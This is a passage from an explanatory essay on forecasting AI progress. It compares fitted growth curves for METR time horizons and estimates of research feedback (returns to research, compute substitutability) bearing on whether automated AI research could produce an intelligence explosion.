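*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from early 2026, fits several growth curves to METR's results, not just an exponential. It treats the tasks like exam questions, assigning an ability to each AI system and a difficulty to each task. A task's difficulty tends to rise with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it, but tasks of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty. According to the reanalysis, a task that is one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for AI systems as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

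The four curves describe how ability changes with the release date. On the linear curve, ability rises steadily and the horizon grows exponentially. On the quadratic curve, ability accelerates, so doubling times shrink, but the horizon stays finite at every date. The power law can curve upward or downward, and the saturating curve levels off. The table shows when the first three curves reach 50 percent horizons of one month and 125 years. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with fully automated programming.

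| Curve | One month: mean date | 95 percent interval | 125 years: mean date | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |

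The saturating curve almost never reaches either threshold. Among the other three, the choice of curve matters more the further ahead the threshold lies. Going from one month to 125 years takes between ten and eleven doublings. Those doublings take almost four years on the linear curve, which has a constant doubling time of 4.3 months, and about two years on the quadratic curve.

All four curves fit the existing results almost equally well. Their predicted probabilities of success have the same average squared error, 0.067, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50 percent. The reanalysis also cross-validated them, omitting one result at a time and adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the curves assigned to the omitted results. The curves differ by at most about six points on this score.

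A gap of six points means that the best curve gave the omitted results, taken together, about 400 times the probability that the worst one did, so it is not obviously small. *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* explains that the quantity of interest is the difference between two scores, which is itself an estimate. The reanalysis gives a standard error for each score separately, which is a poor guide to the uncertainty in the difference. Two curves tend to do badly on the same surprising results, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared error. A gap of six points could therefore be informative even if each score has a much larger standard error.

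A better reason not to choose a curve by these scores is that the reanalysis lets each system's ability deviate from the trend. If the analyst leaves out one result, the system's other results still show its ability, so the trend adds very little to the prediction. All four curves could then score about equally even if one was badly wrong about the following year. A test of the trend would have to leave out whole systems, preferably the newest.

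The reanalysis also included an equation with a blow-up date. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of probabilities for each unknown and adjusts them to the data. METR's data hardly changed the probabilities for the blow-up date, so a forecaster who used this method would get back roughly the date she had assumed at the start.

### Replies from METR, and a bend in 2024

A METR researcher replied that the reanalysis covered only the systems in the newer dataset, while the full record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected the full record to favour an exponential, or a power law that bends slightly upwards. The reanalyst then added the older systems, and the gap between the scores shrank to about three points. The full record has a visible kink, so none of the smooth curves followed it well.

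Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, then fitted two straight lines joined at a bend. The bend fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times the slope before. A method for combining models gave the bent line 64 percent of the weight and the single straight line most of the rest, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

Garfinkel and Christiano's dispute about the Industrial Revolution is also over whether growth bent or accelerated smoothly, but on a scale of centuries instead of years. If AI companies sped up growth with one change around 2024, such as training systems to reason at length before answering, growth may continue at its new exponential rate or slow down. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizeable share of computing power and could no longer expand faster than the rest.

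The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 shows no such slowdown so far, but it does not establish whether growth is steady or accelerating. The linear curve implies a constant doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The quadratic curve implies an average of about three months between the end of 2025 and late 2027. The reported figure lies between the two and comes from a different set of tasks.

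The reanalysis also claimed that METR's 80 percent horizons were about ten times too long. For Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes and the reanalysis gave about five. METR's staff disputed the claim, and the author withdrew part of the explanation for it. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian model, which gave 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken poor estimates of human time for real differences in difficulty, since only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times. A tenfold error is little more than three doublings, so it moves the date of a 125-year horizon by less than two years, which is less than the choice between the linear and quadratic curves moves it.

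### An S-curve with a ceiling of three and a half hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data support a plateau just as well. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, each among the best when it appeared. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. The logistic curve typically missed by about five minutes and METR's exponential by about 18 (mean squared errors of 27 and 340).

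That comparison favours the logistic curve because it measures errors in minutes. Putting GPT-2's horizon at a full minute instead of about a second, an error by a factor of about 60, would add only about 1 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10 percent would add 188. The result depends almost entirely on the last few systems. METR fitted its line to logarithms, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues scored that line by squared error in minutes, which their own curve was fitted to minimise. Their curve also has three adjustable parameters, while METR's line has two. They acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

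The logistic curve fits the measured horizons poorly on a logarithmic scale. To rise as steeply as the horizons did in the middle of 2025, it has to start near zero, which would give GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second.

The ceiling is twice the horizon at the inflection. The readings for o3 and Grok 4 put the horizon at about 1 hour 45 minutes in early June 2025, so the ceiling is about three and a half hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 days after the last system in the sample, and its horizon on the same task suite was 4 hours 49 minutes. The lower end of its interval was still below the ceiling, so this result was not decisive. But Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16, more than four times the ceiling.

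METR changed its task suite between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the change does not explain the difference, because Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours 53 minutes on the new suite, almost the same as before. Even the lower figure for Opus 4.6, which excludes the public tasks, is about twice the ceiling.

These readings refute the fitted curve, including its inflection point in June 2025. They do not refute S-curves in general, because an S-curve with a ceiling of a year, or of a century, would also have looked exponential so far. Ge and colleagues had said that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The failure of their curve supports extending that point to other fitted curves, since the one that best fitted the recent measurements was wrong within months.

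They also proposed a model in which the horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for a system's basic abilities and one for the reasoning added by later training. Their fit put the first curve's inflection in November 2024 and the second's in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's until July 2026 and then levelled off. The update of November 2026 is evidence against a plateau that early, though its new tasks make the comparison imperfect.

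This model is harder to refute because it allows for new breakthroughs. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and flattens after the last inflection. Its percentage growth rate can only fall, so faster growth requires another component. If horizons keep growing, a defender can say that a third S-curve has begun. Kurzweil's law also relies on successive S-curves, but he expects the next one to arrive on time, while Ge and colleagues see no guarantee that it will. The horizons alone cannot settle that disagreement. *Position*, the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating such forecasts.

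### One parameter in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolates METR's horizons to estimate when AI will automate programming and later become superintelligent. Its model has a parameter, d, for how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. If d = 1, every doubling takes the same amount of progress and growth is exponential. If d is below 1, each doubling takes less. With steady progress and a first doubling time T, the whole infinite series of doublings takes

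T + dT + d²T + … = T/(1 − d)

This is the hyperbola again, with a feedback exponent ε of 0.12 when d = 0.92 and 0.23 when d = 0.85. If the first doubling takes 4.3 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 54 months with d = 0.92 and 29 months with d = 0.85.

With the model's default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With values chosen to match the *AI 2027* scenario, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034. In his note, an author of METR's original paper warns that changing d can move the arrival of the first automated coder, an AI system that could take over programming work, anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on d.

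The difference would be very hard to detect in the measurements. If d = 0.92, the doubling after one that took 4.3 months would be only about ten days shorter, while the interval for Opus 4.5 alone covers 15 months of progress.

The case for a value below 1 is therefore mostly conceptual. If an AI system could eventually do every task that people can do, however long, its horizon would be infinite. To become infinite, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. The METR author considers this a good argument. But the argument includes no date for the start of this faster growth, so a forecaster could accept it and still expect exponential growth until 2040.

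It also assumes that AI systems fail at long tasks because the tasks are too hard for them. They may instead fail because longer tasks give them more chances to make a fatal mistake. A system with a 1 percent chance of making such a mistake in each hour's worth of human work has a 50 percent horizon of about 69 hours. Cutting the chance to 0.1 percent raises the horizon to about 690 hours, but only a system that never makes a fatal mistake would have an infinite horizon. If mistakes are the cause, the horizon could keep growing exponentially as error rates fall by a constant percentage each year. A supporter of the AI Futures model could answer that people complete projects lasting years despite making mistakes, because they notice and correct them. Testing whether AI systems will learn to do this equally well would require tasks much longer than those METR has used.

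The pseudonymous writer titotal criticised an earlier version of the model in 2025. In its superexponential option, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.3 months, infinitely many doublings take 43 months in total, whether today's systems have a horizon of one hour or one second. Titotal objected that this assumption largely fixed the answer in advance and that the curve had little support in METR's past data. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors, but he defended superexponential growth with the argument about infinite horizons. He also argued that forecasters must make a best guess even with little evidence. The two positions are compatible if readers treat the resulting date as a judgement about d and use METR's data only for the starting point and the recent pace.

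### Straight line or explosion?

The argument so far has measured progress by the horizon, but the research organisation Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI finds that the best systems have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Progress looks linear on this index but explosive when measured in minutes, as METR does.

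The two pictures are nearly the same because their underlying equations are. Both methods assume that the chance of success, or the score on a benchmark, depends on the difference between a system's ability and the difficulty of the test. In METR's formula, ability is the logarithm of the horizon, so as ability rises steadily, the horizon in minutes grows exponentially. Epoch AI's index rises 14 points a year and METR's horizon doubles every 4.3 months, so five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon.

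Neither scale is obviously the right one for "capability". In minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the logarithmic scale it was 1.3 doublings, a modest step. The minutes have a clear meaning, but human working time may rise exponentially with difficulty. A child might need weeks to solve a problem that takes a mathematician a minute, and few people would call the mathematician ten thousand times more capable. The index has a similar weakness, because the size of each point depends on the S-shaped formula that Epoch AI assumes to relate ability to score. Another formula could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others while leaving the ranking of systems almost unchanged.

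A change of scale can even produce a blow-up date. This happens if the share of tasks a system passes rises by ten percentage points a year and a forecaster plots the odds of success, the ratio of passes to failures.

| Years from now | Tasks passed | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 70% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 80% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The odds follow a hyperbola with a blow-up date five years away, but on that date the system merely passes the last task on the test.

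*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI system's success rate falls to that of people. Opus 4.5 had almost caught up with METR's human testers at every length, so the two curves crossed only at a task length of more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon falls to 36 minutes, but the estimated date at which AI matches people moves only from early to late 2026. The forecast date of a concrete event can therefore be more stable than the quantity used to derive it.

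The day a system first completes a particular month-long project does not depend on the scale either. But forecasters have to extend a line to predict that day, and which line looks straight depends on the scale. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon about seven hours longer. If the horizon kept growing by seven hours every two and a half months, it would take more than four years to reach a working month of 167 hours. If it doubled every 4.3 months, it would take about 16 months.

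The apparent acceleration in 2024 may also come partly from how progress is measured. METR's shortest tasks and most of its longer ones come from different collections, and the trend steepens at about the point where the best systems had mastered the short tasks. If the longer tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would look faster after that point. Epoch AI's index also speeds up in 2024, but new benchmarks that emphasise mathematics, programming and reasoning arrived at about the same time. Changes in the tests could therefore have distorted both measures, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

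The apparent shape of the curve also depends on whether unreleased systems are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR examined progress at Anthropic in late 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Someone looking only at publicly released systems can still describe the record as one jump, at Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. The acceleration is clearer when unreleased systems are included. Outsiders who fit curves to public releases may therefore get a curve that doesn't match progress inside the companies.

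Results also differ for tasks outside the test suite. METR's method has produced time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark also overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. His main evidence is OpenAI's data on how well its agents do its own researchers' work. In March 2026, the agents completed 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13 percent of those that would take four to eight. By the autumn, the figures were 46 and 35 percent, according to the Russian-language report. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the agents improved.

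A rough calculation with METR's formula shows how much the growth rate depends on the measure. If the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, an increase of about 160 percent in roughly seven months, though still far below a working week. The 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the agents improved most on the longer tasks and the curve became shallower. These estimates are crude because they extrapolate well below the two-hour tasks. If these trends continued, the 50 percent horizon would double again in about five months, but the 80 percent horizon would take more than a year to double.

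## Can estimates of the feedback loop settle the date?

Weak feedback hardly bends the curve of AI progress until late, so the record so far does not show whether the feedback exponent ε is above zero. A forecaster could instead study what causes the growth. If she knew how much research it takes to improve AI, and how much research the improved AI can do, she could calculate ε before the curve bends. Epidemiologists similarly estimate how many people each patient infects. If the number is above one, they expect the outbreak to grow, even if there are too few cases to show a trend.

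### The research equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation that economists apply to innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. If next year's methods need a third of the computing power to reach the same performance, A has tripled. E is research effort, which for now means the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, so doubling E makes progress 2^λ times faster. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

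While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it, E depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so that E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

where c = k^λ. This is the growth equation introduced earlier, with ε = λ − β. Chan and colleagues state the condition for an explosion in terms of the returns to research, r = λ/β. Since ε = β(r − 1), growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1 and exponential if r equals 1. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls over time.

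Their central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39 and ε is 0.39. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2.64, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2.01. The growth rate therefore rises by 31 percent, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. Chan and colleagues calculate that, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

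Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes a full 4.5 months, which puts the blow-up at 19 months. The formula t* = 1/(εg) gives 16.7 months because it has progress speeding up during the first doubling. They do not expect progress to actually become infinite, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

The step E = kA is exact only if A measures how efficiently a given AI system runs. Existing estimates of r instead use the efficiency of training, which improves the quality of AI researchers rather than their number. Suppose a tenfold improvement in A is worth only five times as many researchers, so that E grows as A^0.7. The condition for a blow-up is then 0.7r > 1. With r = 1.39, the product is 0.97, so there is no blow-up.

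The error could also go the other way, because a large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Better AI systems would then add more than the equation assumes. A thousand copies of one excellent researcher might also do better or worse than a thousand different people. The copies would share her blind spots, but they would all be as good as she is, while a company that hires a thousand people has to accept weaker candidates as it goes on.

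### What steady growth cannot reveal

To estimate r, a forecaster needs past data on software quality and research effort. Suppose that both have grown at steady percentage rates, g_A and g_E. Dividing the research equation by A gives

g_A = A^(−β)E^λ

The left side is constant, so the right side must be constant too. The factor A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg_A and the factor E^λ grows at the rate λg_E. They cancel only if βg_A = λg_E, and therefore

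r = λ/β = g_A/g_E

A record of steady growth thus determines the ratio r = λ/β but neither exponent separately. Values of 0.70 and 0.505 fit such a record exactly as well as 1.40 and 1.01, and r is 1.39 in both cases. But the blow-up date depends on the difference between the exponents, ε, so knowing r exactly does not settle it. With the smaller pair, ε is 0.195 instead of 0.39, and the blow-up is 33 months away instead of 16.7.

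One reason to doubt the larger pair is that a λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than twice as fast, though researchers often duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than the separate exponents. If λ is at most 1 and r is 1.39, the blow-up is at least 23 months away.

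A sudden change in research effort would make it possible to estimate the exponents separately. If a laboratory doubled its research staff overnight and progress became 1.6 times faster, λ would be about 0.7. Steady hiring cannot provide this information, just as steady growth in production cannot show whether Moore's law or Wright's law explains falling costs.

Any error in measuring effort also causes an error in r. Ho and Whitfill give figures for the AI company OpenAI since late 2022. Its staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year, which multiplied it by 2.3 every year. Its computing power grew at about 1.3 a year, or 3.7-fold. They take software quality to have grown at about 1.1 a year, or threefold.

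A forecaster could reasonably count only staff as effort, since AI systems are supposed to replace staff. She could also count computing power, because researchers need it for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and give it that weight in their measure of effort. The table shows r for both measures. The last column uses the faster software progress that Chan and colleagues assume, a doubling every 4.5 months.

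| Measure of effort | Growth of effort per year | r if software quality triples every year | r if it doubles every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 0.85 | 1.29 | 2.17 |
| Computing power and staff, weighted two to one | 1.15 | 0.96 | 1.61 |

Under the slower of two published estimates of software progress, r is above the threshold if only staff are counted and just below it if computing power is included. Data from the same company over the same years can therefore imply either a blow-up or a gradual slowdown. The choice between the two estimates of software progress matters even more.

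Neither measure includes research outside the company, although OpenAI relies on ideas from universities. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Including them would lower g_E and raise r, but nobody has good records of how much computing power academics used.

### Estimates from chess engines to language models

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated returns to research for several kinds of software. Their best data came from computer chess, where the open-source engine Stockfish has a detailed record of improvement. They found an r of 0.825, too low for an explosion. They also found that dividing one growth rate by the other probably overestimates the returns for chess substantially.

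They had less information for the other fields, and the 90 percent intervals are wide. Ho and Whitfill later estimated r for three areas of AI, and Chan and colleagues report the intervals.

| Field | Study | 90 percent interval for r |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 0.245–3.095 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logical puzzles) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.279–6.897 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 0.821–2.420 |
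| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 0.727–2.094 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 0.459–3.673 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | 0.380–2.708 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.069–3.212 |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and Chan and colleagues averaged the exponents behind them to get 1.40 and 1.01. The interval for language models lies entirely above 1, which seems to be good evidence for an explosion, but it relies on the number of published language-processing papers as a measure of effort. That count excludes computer vision research, to which the "residual connections" used in language models owe much.

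For output, Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each area of AI instead of a series of measurements, so their Bayesian estimates depend partly on the probabilities they assumed beforehand. They chose starting assumptions under which exponential growth was the typical outcome. If training systems to reason has sped up software progress in recent years, an average rate would not show it.

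A more serious difficulty is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives a large advantage at high levels of computing power and a small one at low levels. A forecaster who credits the whole gain to researchers will expect AI systems doing research to repeat it on a constant stock of computers. Chan and colleagues therefore expect this problem to bias r upwards. They also mention that most estimates leave out improvements companies make after a model's initial training, which biases r downwards.

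Even in economics, the equation's record is mixed. Erdil and colleagues examined the productivity of the economy and found remarkably weak evidence that their measure of research effort affected it. The evidence of an effect was much stronger for computer chess. So the equation seems to work best in a field where r appears to be below 1, though a chess engine is a small project compared with a language model.

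### From an interval for r to a range of dates

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li and co-authors calculate how uncertainty about r affects the date. They use the interval from 0.727 to 2.094 for r, assume that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and set β at 1.01. They measure time from full automation, when software quality is growing at a rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

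On these assumptions, r has a 74 percent chance of being above 1. If it is, the median wait for the blow-up is 17.3 months, but the wait has a 15 percent chance of exceeding five years and a 7 percent chance of exceeding ten. Overall, the model gives a 69 percent chance of a blow-up within ten years of full automation and a 26 percent chance that one never happens.

Values of r just above 1 produce the long waits, because the blow-up date is t* = 1/(β(r − 1)g). The wait is 64 months if r is 1.1 and more than 53 years if r is 1.01. An error of 0.09 in r can move the date by about 48 years, and all the published intervals for r allow much larger errors.

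These waits also make the average infinite. When t is large, the chance of waiting more than t months is about 8.7/t, which halves each time t doubles. Waits of 10 to 20 years add about six months to the average. Waits of 20 to 40 years are half as likely but twice as long, so they add another six months. Each further doubling adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. A forecaster using this model can give a median or a probability for each decade, but not an expected date.

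Li and co-authors do not vouch for the interval. Applying the same method to the interval for language models gives a 97 percent chance that r is above 1, and a median wait of about seven months if it is. Both results also assume that β is known. Steady growth data would be consistent with a β half as large, which would double every wait.

### When computing power stays the same

In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers multiplies while the stock of computers they need for experiments stays roughly constant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the result depends on how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, careful thought can make up for missing experiments. If it is below 1, the available computing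 power limits research effort, however many researchers there are.

The table shows how much total effort rises if the workforce grows a thousandfold and computing power stays the same. It assumes that the two inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity σ | Rise in research effort | Condition for a blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266-fold | r above 1 |
| 1 | 32-fold | r above 2 |
| 0.5 | Twofold | β below 0 |

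A β below 0 means ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to start an explosion.

They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers during those years. σ is above 1 if companies respond to a 1 percent fall in the relative price of computing power by using more than 1 percent more of it per researcher. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other.

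Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, to allow for the possibility that researchers need larger experiments to learn what works as the largest models grow. They measured the input as the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, instead of raw computing power, and estimated σ at −0.10. The true value can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

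Both estimates use the same observations, in which companies devoted a rising share of their research spending to computing power. One uses the price of computing power, which was falling, so the companies must have bought much more of it, apparently in place of people. The other uses the price of an experiment near the scale of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that this price rose faster than wages, and since the companies still devoted a rising share of their spending to computing power, they apparently could not replace it with people.

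The estimate based on raw computing power has better data. But if only raw computing power mattered, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. This favours the estimate based on experiments, but that estimate also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year, which meant assuming that the number of large experiments had never changed.

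The estimate of σ for raw computing power fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although its standard error of 0.10 means that a value of 1 is still plausible. In the long run, a σ of 0.89 would prevent a blow-up unless β were negative. However, if the two inputs start out equally important, effort could still rise about 300-fold before it reached its ceiling.

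Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case, σ = 1, and give computing power a weight of two-thirds. Only a third of r then counts towards an explosion, so their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold.

Better use of small experiments might remove the bottleneck. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand of them with the compute that one full-size experiment would take. But a fixed advantage like this does not change the condition for a blow-up. To change it, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting large models' results from small ones, so that the advantage grew with A.

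Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly. A laboratory could assign computing budgets to researchers at random and compare how much progress they make. It could also check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Such experiments would vary one input at a time, which never happened in the historical record. But only a few companies can afford the largest runs, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments alone would settle the matter.

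### Before the loop closes

All of these waits start at full automation, which has not happened yet. In a note that METR (2026) published, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill blame much of the confusion about self-improvement on conflicting definitions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, their July 2026 paper with seven other economists, examines how AI may speed up AI research. It counts acceleration as self-sustaining only if AI systems can keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. According to Chan and colleagues, the gains from automation had not reached that threshold, but newer systems were probably approaching it.

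A simplified version of the research equation shows why partial automation may not produce a blow-up. Suppose that doubling the AI workforce, with the human workforce unchanged, multiplies research effort by 2^s, where s lies between 0 and 1. The condition for a blow-up is then sr > 1. This means s has to exceed 0.72 if r = 1.39, and 0.83 if r = 1.2. If r is below 1, even full automation is not enough. A laboratory's report that AI writes most of its code is not an estimate of s, because the remaining human work may limit progress.

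The pace of progress at the moment of automation is also unknown. Chan and colleagues start their calculation from today's pace, but they estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. With λ = 1.40, a thousandfold increase in effort would immediately make progress almost 16,000 times faster. Few people would believe that, because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. Economists have checked such equations against growth of a few percent a year, which is far from these conditions. Even a modest jump would change the date, though. If automation tripled the pace at the start, every wait calculated from today's pace would be a third as long.

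Delays have the opposite effect. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that a blow-up is impossible if every round of improvement takes some minimum time. Growth can still be explosive, however. Li and co-authors examine a version of the research equation in which every improvement takes three months to reach the AI workforce. With r = 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software ten times better than today's would then be 100 times better than today's after one doubling and 10,000 times better after two.

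People can also weaken the loop on purpose by assigning AI researchers to other work, such as safety. If a company always diverts half of them, the wait becomes 2.6 times as long under the equation with λ = 1.40, but growth still ends in a blow-up. To turn hyperbolic growth into exponential growth at the central values, the company would have to divert a rising share, reaching 47 percent when software was ten times better than today's and 85 percent when it was a thousand times better. Even a perfect measurement of r would not reveal the date, because the date also depends on what companies and governments decide.

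### Is sustained acceleration an extraordinary claim?

When the evidence is this uncertain, much depends on which side bears the burden of proof. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) places it on those who expect an intelligence explosion. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that self-improving machines would then grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they surpassed us by orders of magnitude.

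One of his examples is a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers such growth so unlikely from the start that a few suggestive arguments are not enough to make it credible. He points out that many quantities, including world population, have grown rapidly for a while and then slowed.

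He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount, adjusted for inflation, led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and companies sustained Moore's law only by investing far more labour and money.

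These cases show that β is above zero, but the research equation already allows for that. An explosion depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty of research, and the semiconductor case suggests that it could. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. Research effort rose about 18-fold, or about four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of about 5. That figure is too high for a loop driven by labour alone, because the measure of effort also includes spending on equipment, and better chips cannot improve the next generation until someone builds a factory. Still, research productivity can fall steeply even when r is well above 1.

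Thorstad's point about duration is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, and they do not know how much progress is possible before then. Data from the past decade cannot show what r will be after software has improved a millionfold. Thorstad also asks what "intelligence" could mean in the claim that machine intelligence has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years. The estimates of r do not depend on the answer, because they measure efficiency. Ho and Whitfill think intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r. They also think each gain in intelligence may help research more, which would raise it.

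In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author reply to recent critics by separating a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. For the strong version, they offer evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when the growth it describes would occur. They also argue that the weak version has better arguments for it, faces weaker objections, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety.

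The research equation supports the idea that progress could be dangerously fast without a blow-up. Suppose that λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so that r is only 0.8, and that automation raises research effort tenfold at once. Progress becomes 6.3 times faster and then gradually slows. If software quality was doubling every 4.5 months before automation, the first year brings more than three years' worth of progress at the old pace, and progress is still almost twice as fast as before at the end of that year. To forecast a burst like this, someone has to estimate when AI will take over the research and how much effort it will add at that moment. She can't get either number from r, and she doesn't have to show that r is above 1.

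## What have actual tests of singularity forecasts found?

Estimates of the feedback loop don't settle when a singularity would happen, but forecasters have been naming dates for more than a century, and some of those dates have passed. Researchers have also looked for early signs of a singularity in economic statistics and bond prices. A failed date is evidence against the forecaster's reasoning. If economic statistics show no such signs, that is evidence against a theory of how AI would change the economy. If bond prices show none, that is evidence only against the idea that investors expect a singularity.

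### Expired and pending dates

Good's deadline for an ultraintelligent machine and von Foerster's date for doomsday have both passed. Good's failed forecast is evidence against his estimate of how hard the machine would be to build, but not against his argument about the feedback loop it would start.

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is still open. He based it on the trend in computer hardware and assumed that greater-than-human intelligence would follow soon after hardware became powerful enough. If 2030 ends without such intelligence, that assumption will be the most likely error, because by one estimate the hardware already exists. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, put the capacity of the human brain at around a billion billion calculations per second and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2017. Frontier was the first to do so on the official Top500 ranking,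 in 2022.

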